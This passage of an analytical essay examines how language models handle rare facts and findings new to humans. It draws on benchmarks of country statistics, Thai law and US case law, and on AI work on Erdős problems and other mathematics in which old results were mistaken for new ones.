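Country statistics are a cleaner test, because one can ask exactly the same question about every country. Moayeri, Tabassi and Feizi (2024), in *WorldBench*, asked 20 models released in 2023 for 11 World Bank statistics, such as population and unemployment, on about 200 countries. They scored each answer a against the true figure b:

error = |a − b| / max(a, b)

A model that answers 8 million when the true figure is 10 million has an error of 0.2. The average error was 0.32 for North America and 0.46 for Sub-Saharan Africa. It was 0.35 for high-income countries and 0.48 for low-income ones. The 15 countries with the largest errors were all low-income, and the 15 with the smallest were all high-income.

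The World Bank's own tables give every country the same space, and they were probably in the models' training data. The 650 answers that named the World Bank as their source had an average error of 0.47. If training data explain the gap, it is probably because other texts repeat the figures for rich countries more often. Moayeri and colleagues suspect a similar cause but did not measure it.

The choice of statistics may also exaggerate the gap. Nearly everyone in a rich country has electricity, so "100%" is a safe guess there. The error measure is also relative, so the same mistake counts for more when the true figure is small. Overstating carbon emissions by 0.1 tonnes per person gives an error of 0.33 if the true figure is 0.2 tonnes, but only 0.01 if it is 10.

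Later tests have also found regional gaps. *TiEBe* (2025) used more than 23,000 questions about notable events in 23 regions and found substantial gaps in every model it tested. In *Understanding Inequality of LLM Fact-Checking over Geographic Regions* (2025), every model judged statements from the Global North more accurately than statements from the Global South. *ListQA* (2026) found the weakest recall on African and Asian subjects, whatever the model's size or developer. But models did well on South American subjects, so a region's wealth does not fully explain the pattern. North American subjects make up 78% of *ListQA*, so its overall score largely hides the gap.

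Badhe and colleagues describe how tokenizers designed for English split words from less-written languages into many small tokens, which makes the words harder for models to learn. They also cite a test in which models ranked US holidays accurately but did much worse on important cultural events in Sub-Saharan Africa and Southeast Asia. A holiday may be rare in the training data even if an entire country knows it.

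Thai law is a good recent test because most writing about it is in Thai. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) tested 33 models on 500 questions taken from court decisions. Each model answered from memory, then with a search tool, and then with the relevant sections of law provided. Scores run from 0 to 10 and follow the Thai bar examination's marking scheme. The last column gives the share of sections cited from memory that do not exist.

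| Model | From memory | With search | With the sections | Invented sections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 7.40 | 7.78 | 8.04 | 0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 6.17 | 7.54 | 7.63 | 0.03% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 3.08 | 4.80 | 5.89 | 14.9% |
| OpenThaiGPT 8B | 0.95 | 0.87 | 1.90 | 23.8% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano Omni | 1.23 | 1.45 | 2.78 | 53.0% |

The strongest models now almost never invent sections of Thai law. One model can therefore routinely recall rare facts that another cannot, even though those facts are just as familiar to Thai lawyers in either case.

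A model can cite a real section that is the wrong one for the case. Akarajaradwong and colleagues also compared the sections each model cited with those the court had used. Their measure runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missing sections and extra ones. Answering from memory, all but one of the commercial models scored only between 0.26 and 0.60.

Extra training on Thai legal text did not help much either. OpenThai 2.0 Legal scored 1.18 from memory, slightly below the 1.23 of Nemotron 3 Nano Omni, the model it was built from.

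### Court decisions

A minor court decision may appear in little text, but the parties, their lawyers and the judge all know who won. In *Large Legal Fictions*, Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) drew 5,000 decisions from each of three levels of US federal courts: the Supreme Court, the courts of appeals below it, and the district courts, where most federal cases begin. They asked four models 14 kinds of question. On questions with a known answer, GPT-4 hallucinated 58% of the time and Llama 2 88%.

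Averaged over these questions, errors became more common from the highest courts to the lowest. Individual questions did not all follow that pattern, as GPT-4's error rates show. (The prompts included a few worked examples.)

| Question | Supreme Court | Courts of appeals | District courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which court decided this case? | 0% | 49% | 83% |
| Who wrote the opinion? | 80% | 96% | 92% |
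| Which earlier case does it cite? | 83% | 96% | 93% |
| What is the case's citation? | 69% | 47% | 27% |

The first row exaggerates the effect of obscurity because the question included the case's citation, which reveals the level of court. The model therefore had only one possible answer for Supreme Court cases, but 13 for courts of appeals and 94 for district courts.

The last row shows the opposite pattern. Dahl and colleagues count "I don't know" as correct, so the reason may be that GPT-4 declined to answer more often on obscure cases. But they describe such refusals as generally rare, so this may not be the whole explanation.

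Prominence had a clearer effect within the Supreme Court. Dahl and colleagues ranked its cases by their place in the network of citations between decisions, and for three of the four models, errors fell sharply in roughly the top tenth. Models did best on decisions from 1953 to 1969 and worst on the oldest and newest. They did worse on the D.C. Circuit than on any other court of appeals, though lawyers generally consider it the most influential, so a court's standing among lawyers evidently doesn't reliably predict how accurately models answer questions about its decisions.

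Those figures are out of date. In *Commit or Abstain?*, Demir (2026) gave newer models a case's citation and five possible holdings (a holding is the legal point that a court decided). The strongest models picked the right holding about three times in four, compared with one in five by chance. Choosing from a list is easier than answering an open question, but the result still shows that the models had learned a good deal of case law.

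They were worse at recognising when no answer was right. In another test, Demir showed models the passage that cited the case, replaced the true holding with a similar one from elsewhere, and added the option "none of these". The six ordinary language models still chose a wrong holding in 38% to 86% of these items.

A newer model can invent more legal cases than an older one. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave the same 92 drafting tasks to eight successive models from the free version of ChatGPT. About 25% of the citations from GPT-3.5 were to cases that did not exist or had a different name. The rate fell to 1.23% for a GPT-4o model from mid-2024 but was 6.57% for GPT-5.1, released in late 2025.

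GPT-4o invented far fewer case citations than GPT-3.5, even though it cited more obscure cases. GPT-3.5 mostly cited landmark cases, which had been cited a median of more than 500 times, while the median for GPT-4o was as low as 105.

Curran, Sporne and colleagues (2025), in *Place Matters*, took 100 everyday legal problems from an online advice forum, such as a landlord keeping a deposit, and asked three models from late 2024 about the relevant law in Los Angeles, London and Sydney. Two lawyers checked the answers against the legislation. Hallucination rates differed significantly between the cities, although the laws of all three are in English. A local housing lawyer could answer many of these questions immediately.

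### Falsehoods more common than their corrections

In the cases so far, the correct answer was rare in the training data and the model made one up. Sometimes the data also contain a popular wrong answer, which the model is then more likely to give because it appears more often than the correct one.

Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans published TruthfulQA in 2021 to test whether language models repeat common misconceptions, such as the belief that cracking one's knuckles causes arthritis. The best model answered 58% of the 817 questions truthfully, compared with 94% for people. Larger models generally did worse, because a model that is better at reproducing text is also better at reproducing the mistakes in it.

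OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 did only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA at the end of pretraining, but improved greatly after training on human feedback. This suggests that later training can override what is frequent in text. A high score today would be harder to interpret, because the benchmark's questions and answers have been online for years and a newer model may have been trained on them.

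Dahl and colleagues found a related error when they asked models who wrote Supreme Court opinions. All four models named a few justices far too often, perhaps guessing a familiar name when the right one was obscure. Llama 2 favoured Joseph Story, an influential early justice, and PaLM 2 favoured John McLean, who is better known for his dissents.

Users can also supply the falsehood themselves. Dahl and colleagues asked models in what year a case was overruled when no court had ever overruled it. GPT-4 accepted the false premise 53% of the time, and PaLM 2 always did. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) predicts that this will be a particular danger for people without a lawyer, who may describe their problem in terms of popular legal myths. The prediction is plausible, but the paper does not measure the effect.

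Badhe and colleagues explain why training favours the common answer. If a text describes someone born in eighteenth-century France, "peasant" is a safer prediction than the person's real but unusual occupation. Text generation can make this worse, because many systems choose only among the most probable next words and may exclude the correct one even if the model has stored the fact.

Similarly, models can give old facts instead of new ones. Answers from 13 of the 20 models in WorldBench matched the World Bank's figures for 2021 better than those for later years. The older figures were once correct and had more time to spread.

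A statement to which a model gives a low probability may therefore be a true correction to a popular myth.

### Asking the right person or record

When a fact is rare only in the training data, someone can usually check it. A clerk can look up a judgment, and a resident can say which road floods. Models also do better when they can look facts up. In WorldBench, web search cut one model's average error from 0.42 to 0.23 and the gap between rich and poor countries from 0.15 to 0.02. On Thai law, search raised DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's score from 3.79 to 6.39, as high as when it was given the court's sections.

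Search is less useful when the record is hard to find. In LocalBench, it improved Gemini's accuracy by 13.6% but reduced the GPT models' accuracy by 11.4%. Gao and colleagues note that search engines cover county newsletters and local forums poorly, so asking a resident may work better.

Checking can also be slow. Liu and colleagues planted errors in legal briefs and gave GPT-5 access to legal databases. GPT-5 caught 84.4% of them but needed about 15 steps per excerpt. Its combined score for catching errors and avoiding false alarms was 55%, which implies that more than half of its warnings were wrong. Some checks failed because the necessary records were not freely available.

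Confirming that a source exists is not enough either. A public tracker that Demir consulted in October 2026 listed 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations. In 933 of them, someone had cited a real authority for a point it did not support.

The date of the record also matters. In a 2014 case, Thailand's Supreme Court ruled that a dead woman's sister could not claim her old-age payment, because the law did not list siblings as heirs. Parliament added them in 2015. A model got the case wrong when given the current law, but got it right when given the older text. Akarajaradwong and colleagues found that about half of 156,650 Thai decisions cite law that has since changed.

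A careful reader can often overcome these practical difficulties. A claim that is new to everyone has no witnesses or records, so someone has to prove it or make the observation. But an unsuccessful search doesn't show that a claim is new, because a record may exist where nobody thinks to look.

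## Forgotten results that experts take for new ones

A record can be hard to find because the people who need it never read the field it belongs to. Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, described this in a 1986 article, *Undiscovered Public Knowledge*. In his best-known example, medical papers on fish oil reported that it makes blood flow more easily and platelets less likely to clump. Papers on Raynaud's syndrome, in which cold turns the fingers white and numb, reported that patients often have thick blood and platelets that clump readily. Together, these findings suggest that fish oil might relieve Raynaud's. The two groups of researchers hardly ever cited each other, and as far as Swanson could tell, no one had published the idea.

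Three years later, a small clinical trial reported that fish oil helped patients who had Raynaud's on its own, but not those whose symptoms came from another disease.

Swanson's idea was new to humans, although all the evidence for it was in print. A forgotten result is different because someone has already stated it in full, but the people now working on the question don't know that.

### Problems that were only marked as open

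The best counts of forgotten results come from mathematics. Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, scattered thousands of problems through his papers and letters. In 2023 the mathematician Thomas Bloom started a website that collects them and marks each as open or solved. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), the site listed 565 solved and 652 open problems in August 2026. Between the start of 2024 and August 2025, 111 problems changed from open to solved, but mathematicians had solved some of these problems years earlier.

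A problem labelled "open" may already have been solved. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) quotes a working definition in which "open" means that at least one professional mathematician has searched the internet for a published solution and failed to find it.

In October 2025 the mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney was browsing the site and thought problem 339 looked too easy to be open. According to Scientific American, he used to search Google in such cases until he found a reference. This time GPT-5 found one, a solution about twenty years old. Sawhney and Mark Sellke of OpenAI then tried the same thing on other problems. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model found published solutions to ten problems that the site did not mark as solved, and partial progress on ten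 more. At the end of October the site listed 685 of its 1,105 problems as open.

At first, Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice-president, wrote on social media that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. Bloom called this a dramatic misrepresentation and explained that "open" on his site meant only that he did not know of a paper with a solution. Weil deleted the post. In the later write-up, which Weil co-wrote, these results appear in a chapter on literature search.

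Finding the ten solutions was still useful, since ordinary searches had missed them. Bubeck and colleagues think GPT-5 does well at this because it searches by concept rather than exact wording, so it can connect fields that use different vocabularies. Swanson had to read both sets of papers to connect fish oil with Raynaud's.

At Christmas, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, posted a proof of problem 333, which concerns sums of sets of whole numbers. He believed it was the first Erdős problem that a language model had solved on its own before any human. Within hours another user pointed to a 1977 paper that contained the answer. Erdős had co-written it and published it before he posed the question. Barreto admitted the mistake, his second of the kind, and asked everyone on the site to search the literature more carefully.

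### Seven hundred problems and four new answers

Feng and colleagues made the most careful count. In December 2025 they ran Aletheia, a research agent that Google DeepMind had built on its Gemini model, on all 700 problems then marked as open. Aletheia includes a component that checks its own proofs in ordinary language, and this left 212 possible solutions. Mathematicians then graded them, and specialists examined the most promising ones. Twelve responses were too ambiguous to grade, often because the question was itself open-ended. The other 200 divide as follows:

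| Outcome | Responses | Share of the 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 137 | 68.5% |
| Correct, but for a statement Erdős did not mean | 50 | 25% |
| Solution that the model found in the literature | 5 | 2.5% |
| Model's own solution, but someone had it earlier | 4 | 2% |
| No earlier solution found | 4 | 2% |

Only the 13 responses in the last three rows answer the question Erdős meant to ask. Nine of those answers already existed, and there were 34 wrong responses for every apparently new one.

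The 50 in the second row are correct and may be new, but they have almost no value. Some problem statements contain an error or an ambiguous term that makes them trivial if read literally. Problem 75 took some work, and Aletheia solved it correctly. The website had copied the statement accurately from Erdős's paper, but his own wording was flawed. No earlier solution existed because nobody had wanted to ask the question as he wrote it.

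Feng and colleagues at one stage counted nine new results. Further searching and advice from outside experts reduced this to five, and in January 2026 they published that number alongside eight solutions that were already in the literature. A week later they moved problem 935 to the group already in the literature, because a reader recognised its construction. The mathematics was correct in every case, and the count changed only because people found earlier work.

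Searching for earlier work also took longer and was harder than any other part of the project, including checking the proofs. Proof-checking software doesn't help, because it checks only whether a proof is valid, not whether someone proved the theorem earlier.

Mathematicians rarely publish results that turn out to be old in this way. Feng and colleagues suggest that it happens so often with AI because the original human solutions were too simple to attract notice. Old results can easily be overlooked without AI, too. Marshall Hall disproved the conjecture in Problem 707 with a passing example in 1947, decades before Erdős posed it.

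The sample is also biased towards forgotten results, because the problems a model can solve are mostly easy ones, which a human is more likely to have solved already. The proportion of old results should fall as models solve harder problems. The bias hardly applies to the famous conjectures that AI settled later in 2026, because many specialists had studied them for decades.

The error rate is also out of date. Quanta Magazine reports that in May 2026 a newer DeepMind agent solved nine of 353 open Erdős problems for a few hundred dollars each. Feng and colleagues thought that none of the five new results they first listed would make a research paper alone, and that some were at the level of exercises for graduate students.

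### Recalling a proof without its source

A model can reproduce an argument from its training data without mentioning the source or being able to identify it. Feng and colleagues call this "subconscious plagiarism". They checked Aletheia's logs to make sure it had not copied a solution from the internet, but the logs can't show what a model absorbed during training.

Feng and colleagues suspect that this happened with problem 1089, which asks how many points in a high-dimensional space guarantee a given number of different distances. Etsuko and Eiichi Bannai had answered it in a remark in a 1981 paper, apparently without realising that Erdős had asked the question. Aletheia never opened that paper, but the sequel, which has almost the same title and authors, appears repeatedly in its logs. Feng and colleagues think the model very likely picked up the remark in training.

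By contrast, Aletheia probably did not remember its answer to Problem 935. Wouter van Doorn, one of the website's most active contributors, had posted the same construction in November 2025 on the page of a nearly identical problem. Aletheia's training data end before that date, and its logs show no visit to the page, so it cannot have copied van Doorn. It may still have learned the method elsewhere, since experts know it well. Both answers looked new at first, and a reader could not have told from the proofs which one the model had probably remembered.

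Dates are the best evidence in such cases, and Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI designed an experiment around them in August 2025. A recent paper on optimisation had proved a result for step sizes up to 1/L, where L limits how sharply a function can bend. The paper's second version extended the result to 1.75/L, the best possible value. Bubeck gave GPT-5 Pro only the first version and asked for an improvement. The model proved the result up to 1.5/L, by a different method from the second version. The paper was too recent to be in the model's training data, and the logs showed no web search, so GPT-5 Pro had not simply recalled the answer.

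No such test exists for a forgotten result. A result published in 1981 is older than every language model, so it could have been in any model's training data.

Web access makes the problem worse, although it leaves more evidence. Yao, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *OpenFrontiers*, gave seven AI agents 40 mathematical problems that people or AI systems had recently solved. No agent re-solved more than seven without the web, but the best solved 27 with it, nearly always after downloading the published solution. Even without the web, a problem is a fair test only if the model hasn't learned the solution in training, and half of the 110 solved problems in the full collection were solved using key ideas from AI. Yao and colleagues therefore exclude a problem if an earlier model from the same family helped to solve it.

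Models often garble references to real papers. Aletheia did so in its solution to problem 652, whose conclusion appears to be new. The solution relied on a theorem that Aletheia attributed to a 1992 paper by Pach and Sharir, but Feng and colleagues could find no such result. A 1998 paper by the same two mathematicians has a similar theorem with different exponents, which Aletheia had only partly recalled. The argument works once the exponents are corrected.

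Problem 652 also resembles Swanson's example. Its answer follows almost immediately from published theorems, but as far as anyone knows, no one drew that conclusion before AI systems did.

By contrast, Aletheia's answer to problem 333 presented the 1977 paper's argument as its own but cited the paper in the last line. A reader could use that citation to check the answer in minutes. Without it, the answer would have looked like an original proof.

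Research proposals are harder to trace than theorems, because an idea can be reworded completely. For *All That Glitters is Not Novel* (2025), Tarun Gupta and Danish Pruthi asked 13 experts to examine 50 AI-written research documents and look for the sources of the ideas. The experts judged that 24% of the documents paraphrased an existing paper's methods step by step or borrowed heavily from earlier work. Gupta and Pruthi then checked these cases with the researchers who wrote the original papers. Most of the remaining documents also resembled existing work to some degree. Automated plagiarism detectors did poorly at catching the borrowed ideas.

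Asking experts to hunt for sources probably raises the number of matches they report, although serious exaggeration is less likely because the original authors confirmed matches. The models are also old by now, but it remains true that a reviewer who only asks whether a proposal seems original can easily miss a source that a deliberate search would find.

Some evaluators now grade attribution separately from correctness. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes First Proof, a test in which AI systems attempt problems that mathematicians have solved but not yet published. In the test's October 2026 round, a correct proof could lose marks for failing to credit earlier work.

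### How often earlier work turns up

The mathematician Terence Tao set up a public wiki that recorded what AI had contributed to each Erdős problem. Jiang and colleagues counted its entries up to 30 June 2026, after which volunteers stopped updating it. In 57 problems, AI had worked without significant human help and no one had found comparable earlier work. In another 24, AI had also worked largely alone, but someone found comparable work afterwards. The share of these apparently original contributions that turned out to have a precedent is therefore:

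24 / (57 + 24) ≈ 30%

A further 37 problems are left out of this sum because the AI was building on literature that people already knew about.

The 30% is a rough figure. The wiki mixes full solutions with partial, wrong and unverified ones, so the 57 are not all solved problems. The same problem can appear in more than one category, so the total may be below 81. Volunteers chose what to record, and nobody counted the failed attempts. The count also covers only the first wave of results. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős*, a benchmark of 68 problems, notes that OpenAI released over 700 proofs in October 2026, which solved many of the benchmark's problems at once.

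For the contributions already on the list, the share will probably rise over time, because a problem moves from the 57 to the 24 when someone finds an old source and rarely moves back. Four of the eight solutions that Aletheia produced itself turned out to have precedents. Eight is too few for a reliable percentage, but Feng and colleagues searched unusually hard for precedents.

### A contest question and an open problem

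Problems 397 and 728 both concern the middle numbers of Pascal's triangle. AI systems produced proofs of both within weeks of each other, but one of the answers was already known.

Write C(m) for the middle number in row 2m of the triangle, so that C(2) = 6 and C(3) = 20. Problem 397 asks whether there are only finitely many ways to get the same product from two different collections of these numbers. Aletheia found that there are infinitely many, because the following holds for every whole number k from 3 upwards:

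C(k) × C(2k − 2) × C(8k² − 8k + 2) = C(k − 1) × C(2k) × C(8k² − 8k + 1)

For k = 3, this gives C(3) × C(4) × C(50) = C(2) × C(6) × C(49). The two sides are equal because C(50) is 3.96 times C(49), and 20 × 70 × 3.96 = 5,544 = 6 × 924.

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, working with a proof-writing system called Aristotle, later found the same formula. Then someone noticed that the problem was essentially a question from the 2012 test that selects China's team for the International Mathematical Olympiad. One person had called it too easy in an online discussion of that test.

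Professional mathematicians took the formula for new because it was missing from the research literature they had searched, but it was already on the internet, and many contestants would have known it. Contest questions and their solutions circulate widely online, so the result may not have been especially rare in the models' training data.

Problem 728 is about factorials, where n! means the product of all whole numbers from 1 to n. If a + b = n, then a! × b! always divides n! exactly. The problem asks how far a + b can exceed n if a! × b! only has to divide n! times the factorial of the excess. Neither a nor b may be too close to n, which rules out some easy examples. In January 2026, Barreto obtained a proof from GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle that, for infinitely many n, the excess can be close to any chosen multiple of the logarithm of n.

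This time nobody found an earlier solution to the problem. Sothanaphan (2026), in *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*, calls it the first Erdős problem regarded as fully solved by AI alone. The method is less original than the result, because it uses ideas similar to those in Carl Pomerance's earlier proof that for any fixed k, the number n + k divides C(n) for almost every n. The new proof lets k grow with n and handles a more complicated divisor. After seeing it, Pomerance extended his earlier work and reached similar results.

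Barreto stresses that the proof closely follows earlier human arguments. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, describes problem 728 as open but minor and says it was solved with known methods. Under the definition of "new to humans" for statements, however, the answer to 728 qualifies and the answer to 397 does not, although neither required a new technique.

### What an unsuccessful search can establish

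Swanson argued that one can criticise and improve a search but never verify that it has found everything relevant, and that undiscovered public knowledge is therefore likely to exist. For the same reason, no search can prove that a result is new, so Feng and colleagues describe their count of new solutions as an upper bound at best.

They also think it highly plausible that people had already found all the remaining solutions years ago but didn't think them important enough to publish. This is a guess, and they offer no examples. A literature search could not reveal such unpublished solutions. Unpublished work is a problem for more important results too. Liu notes that when OpenAI announced ten mathematical advances in August 2026, researchers in the field raised the possibility that key ideas had come from work they had not yet published.

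Failing to find an earlier source is evidence that a result is new, and the strength of that evidence depends on how likely the search was to find an existing source. Suppose that half of all apparently new solutions have an earlier source, and that a careful search finds it four times out of five. After one failed search, the chance that a source exists is 0.1/0.6, or about 17%. After a second, independent failure, it is 0.02/0.52, or about 4%, and further failures would lower it but never to zero.

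Real searches are rarely independent, because people with the same training look in the same places. Newer tools should help somewhat. Jiang and colleagues mention search engines for theorems, and a test called PriorProof that checks whether a proof technique already appears in a dated collection of machine-checked mathematics. But only a small fraction of mathematics has been machine-checked, and such a collection would probably not include a remark like the Bannais'.

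## New results that can be derived and new facts that must be observed

A language model can reach a claim that is new to humans by something better than luck only if the claim can be derived from what is already known. A new theorem follows from axioms and definitions that textbooks have contained for decades. Nobody can derive the length of a newly found beetle or the result of next week's election, so someone has to observe them.

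Kalai and colleagues' proof relies on picking the correct birthday only after training. That doesn't work for a theorem, because the model has read the axioms, and they already determine whether the theorem is true. The model may still fail to find a proof because of the amount of work involved, but more computation can help with that.

### An exponent that most experts did not expect

Matrix multiplication combines two n-by-n grids of numbers into a third. The schoolbook method takes about n³ operations. Volker Strassen reduced the exponent to about 2.81 in 1969, and by 2024 other researchers had reduced it to 2.371. It can't be lower than 2, because the answer has n² entries. Most experts expected the final value to be 2, according to IFLScience. Quanta Magazine's *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal* (2021) traced opinions about this to people's sense of how the world should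 be.

In October 2026 OpenAI released a matrix multiplication method whose exponent can be brought as close as one likes to 9/4, and on 24 November it released a proof that no method can have an exponent below 9/4. An unnamed internal model produced both. The Russian-language report *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026) gives the exact bound for n × n matrices as at least half of n^(9/4) multiplications or divisions, not counting additions, which is 500 million for n = 10,000.

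The proof works by contradiction and uses a different task, checking lists for repeated entries. A network can do this by sorting a list and comparing neighbouring entries. Kasanmascheff explains in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication* that an exponent below 9/4 would make it possible to compress many such networks into one that would be too small to check the lists.

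A program that repeated the prevailing opinion in its training data would have wrongly answered 2. The mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun has also claimed that the exponent is 2, so his new claim and OpenAI's can't both be right. A proof settles the matter, and OpenAI published a version of its proof for Lean, a program that checks every logical step. The Lean version covers methods that don't use division.

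The same proof contained a result that OpenAI did not announce. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* reports that Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University and Ryan Williams of MIT found it while reading the paper. One intermediate step shows that any circuit of logic gates that checks a list of n items for duplicates needs at least n(log n)ᵃ gates, for some positive constant a. Earlier lower bounds for comparable problems grew only in proportion to n, and Williams called the question almost a black hole for research since the early 1970s.

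Zamir says it is unclear whether anyone at OpenAI noticed the step's importance before publication. The Russian-language report wrongly said that what is apparently the same bound was already known. Mathematicians reading Aletheia's output had made the opposite mistake, taking old results for new ones.

### How much of a solution is new

Subhash Khot proposed the Unique Games Conjecture in 2002. It concerns problems such as dividing a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. It implies that for many such problems, finding even slightly better answers than the standard approximate method does is NP-hard, so a fast way to do it is very unlikely to exist. OpenAI released a proof of the conjecture on 6 October 2026, with a Lean certificate.

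*The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes messages from Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked for years towards a proof. She found the paper almost impossible to read without AI help, and thought many of its citations were irrelevant. But she reported that it introduces a completely new code, built by a strange recursive construction. A code here is a way of spreading information over a longer string so that a few checks can expose errors. She still suspects that a proof with a more natural code exists.

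Moshkovitz had never doubted the conjecture, although many of her colleagues had. The release also included the model's proof that random choices add no real power to programs with very little memory, which hardly anyone had doubted. In 2007, Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg asked whether a quantum computer could carry out any operation quickly if it could consult the right classical lookup table. The model's answer to this question, known as the unitary synthesis problem, was the opposite of what most experts expected.

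Other proofs in the release used existing methods in unexpected places. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes a favourite trick of his, which replaces a geometric space with an object from another branch of mathematics. He had recently used it in a paper with Sabine Braun, and Hannah Alpert had extended that work. Sauer found the trick and both papers in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that he thinks could not be further apart.

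A technique from a small group of papers thus contributed to new and correct results, so rare material in the training data is not only a source of errors. It is unclear whether the model remembered these papers or looked them up. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) note in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the proofs.

Thomas Bloom argues in *FrontierMath Erdős*, which he wrote with Tom Adamczewski of Epoch AI, that many of the Erdős problems AI solved earlier were obscure, and that mathematicians had forgotten them until his website made them popular. He says their solutions were straightforward modifications of well-known techniques. He makes an exception for problems 90, 146 and 183, which were famous in their fields and the subject of many papers, and he calls their solution a watershed.

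Problem 90 is to find how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős conjectured that the maximum grows hardly faster than n. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved this with a construction from algebraic number theory. According to Liu, many mathematicians think the method is new enough for a top journal. Days later, Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos model had independently found a slightly weaker disproof. Two models can plausibly reach the same result separately if it follows from published mathematics, but it would be an extraordinary coincidence if the result were arbitrary, like a birthday.

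Bloom and Adamczewski warn that it is hard to measure how new a solution is. Even a famous problem may be solved by a small change that everyone had missed, and experts may need time to tell a new idea from repackaged work. Humans can therefore learn that a theorem is true from a proof that contains little that is new to them.

Ding (2026), in *AI and Human Approaches to Mathematical Problem Solving*, compared public accounts of AI results on 11 problems with human papers on the same problems. The AI accounts put 0.86 standard deviations more emphasis on connecting different fields and 1.18 less on explaining methods. This fits Sauer's experience, but the study measured how the texts present their results, and a text can emphasize connections between fields that the proof doesn't depend on.

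### Well-known questions with unknown answers

AI has solved widely discussed mathematical problems as well as neglected ones. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most discussed, 32 were solved in the six months before the count in early December 2026, more than from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a year was four. The answers were new to everyone even though the questions appear in many papers.

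The counts don't support some people's suggestion that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples, which are single cases that refute a general claim. Among the 300 most discussed problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Leech and colleagues give a similar figure of 21% for OpenAI's October release.

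Jin, Ke and Sui (2026), in *The Gold Rush in AI4Math*, found a higher share of refutations. They collected 32,944 mathematics papers posted between March and August 2026 and identified 1,712 whose authors disclosed a substantial mathematical contribution from AI. Those papers discussed 717 named open problems. Based on the authors' own descriptions, a language model classified 329 as proved true and 181 as proved false. The rest were partly solved, still open or unclear.

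A reader who had trusted all 510 of those conjectures would therefore have been wrong about 35% of them. Experts had found these conjectures plausible enough to publish, and some had been in print for decades. Frequent repetition in the literature is weak evidence for a statement that nobody has proved.

Models also make many errors on problems of this kind. OpenAI's model attempted about 4,000 problems for the October release and produced results on 372, or about 9%. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI described 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. OpenAI soon withdrew three proofs and repaired 14. Liu's research group ran its own proof-checking agent on 11 of OpenAI's preprints and found mistakes in every one. However, Liu presents these as selected cases, and a mistake in a proof can often be fixed.

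A patient reader can find the faulty step in a false proof without consulting any other record, though, which isn't possible with a false birthday. For the 42% of the 372 results that came with Lean certificates, the reader only has to check whether the formal statement matches the problem that mathematicians had in mind.

Looking things up also seems to help less here than it does for rare facts. Epoch AI reports that giving agents an offline library of mathematics papers made no difference to their accuracy on a set of open conjectures about integer sequences. A relevant passage had raised accuracy considerably on trivia and Thai law because it contained the answer, but no paper in the library could contain the answer to an open conjecture.

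### Physics calculations and a faulty answer key

The answers to calculations in theoretical physics can also be derived if the problem specifies the theory. In October 2026 Chandra and colleagues published TheoPhysEval, a set of 50 research calculations whose answers had not appeared in print. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the final answers right, at an average cost of less than $3 each.

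The graders at first marked several of the model's answers wrong, then found on closer inspection that the model was right and the human solutions contained errors. Any test that defines a hallucination as disagreement with a reference answer would have counted these answers as hallucinations, although they were true and new. The graders could discover the mistake because they could redo the calculations. If the reference answers had been measurements, someone would have had to repeat the experiment.

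These calculations establish what a theory implies, but not whether it describes nature. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* argues that physics is to some degree protected from AI, because experiments are needed to choose between theories that are all viable on paper. The essay places the sciences on a scale from deductive to inductive, with experiment likely to matter more towards the inductive end. This seems right, though the position of the particular question may matter more than that of the field. Biologists do calculations too, and astronomers can derive the date of an eclipse centuries ahead but can only discover a new comet by observing it.

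### When the right answer is an improbable sentence

There is no statistical reason for a model to fail on a systematic fact. But in *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), Tom McCoy and colleagues showed that language models failed more often when the correct output was unlikely text, on tasks where probability should make no difference.

One task was a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the letter a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. The decoding steps are the same whatever the message. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a probable sentence, but only 13% when it was an improbable one. McCoy and colleagues attribute this gap to the original training goal. A model trained to predict likely text tends to produce a likely sentence, even when the rule requires another.

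In 2024 the same group repeated the tests on o1-preview, an early OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering. It did much better overall, but its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. It also tended to write more reasoning when the answer was improbable.

This is a problem for discovery, because a sentence stating a surprising theorem is likely to be improbable too. An exponent of 9/4 contradicted what most of the literature led readers to expect, just as the correct decoding of a strange message is text to which a model assigns low probability. The 2026 proofs show that newer models can reach such answers, but a model could solve many problems and still miss others because it is biased towards familiar conclusions. Of the roughly 3,600 problems on which OpenAI's model produced nothing to release, some may be too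 hard for it and others may have answers that this bias made it less likely to produce, but nobody has yet worked out which are which.

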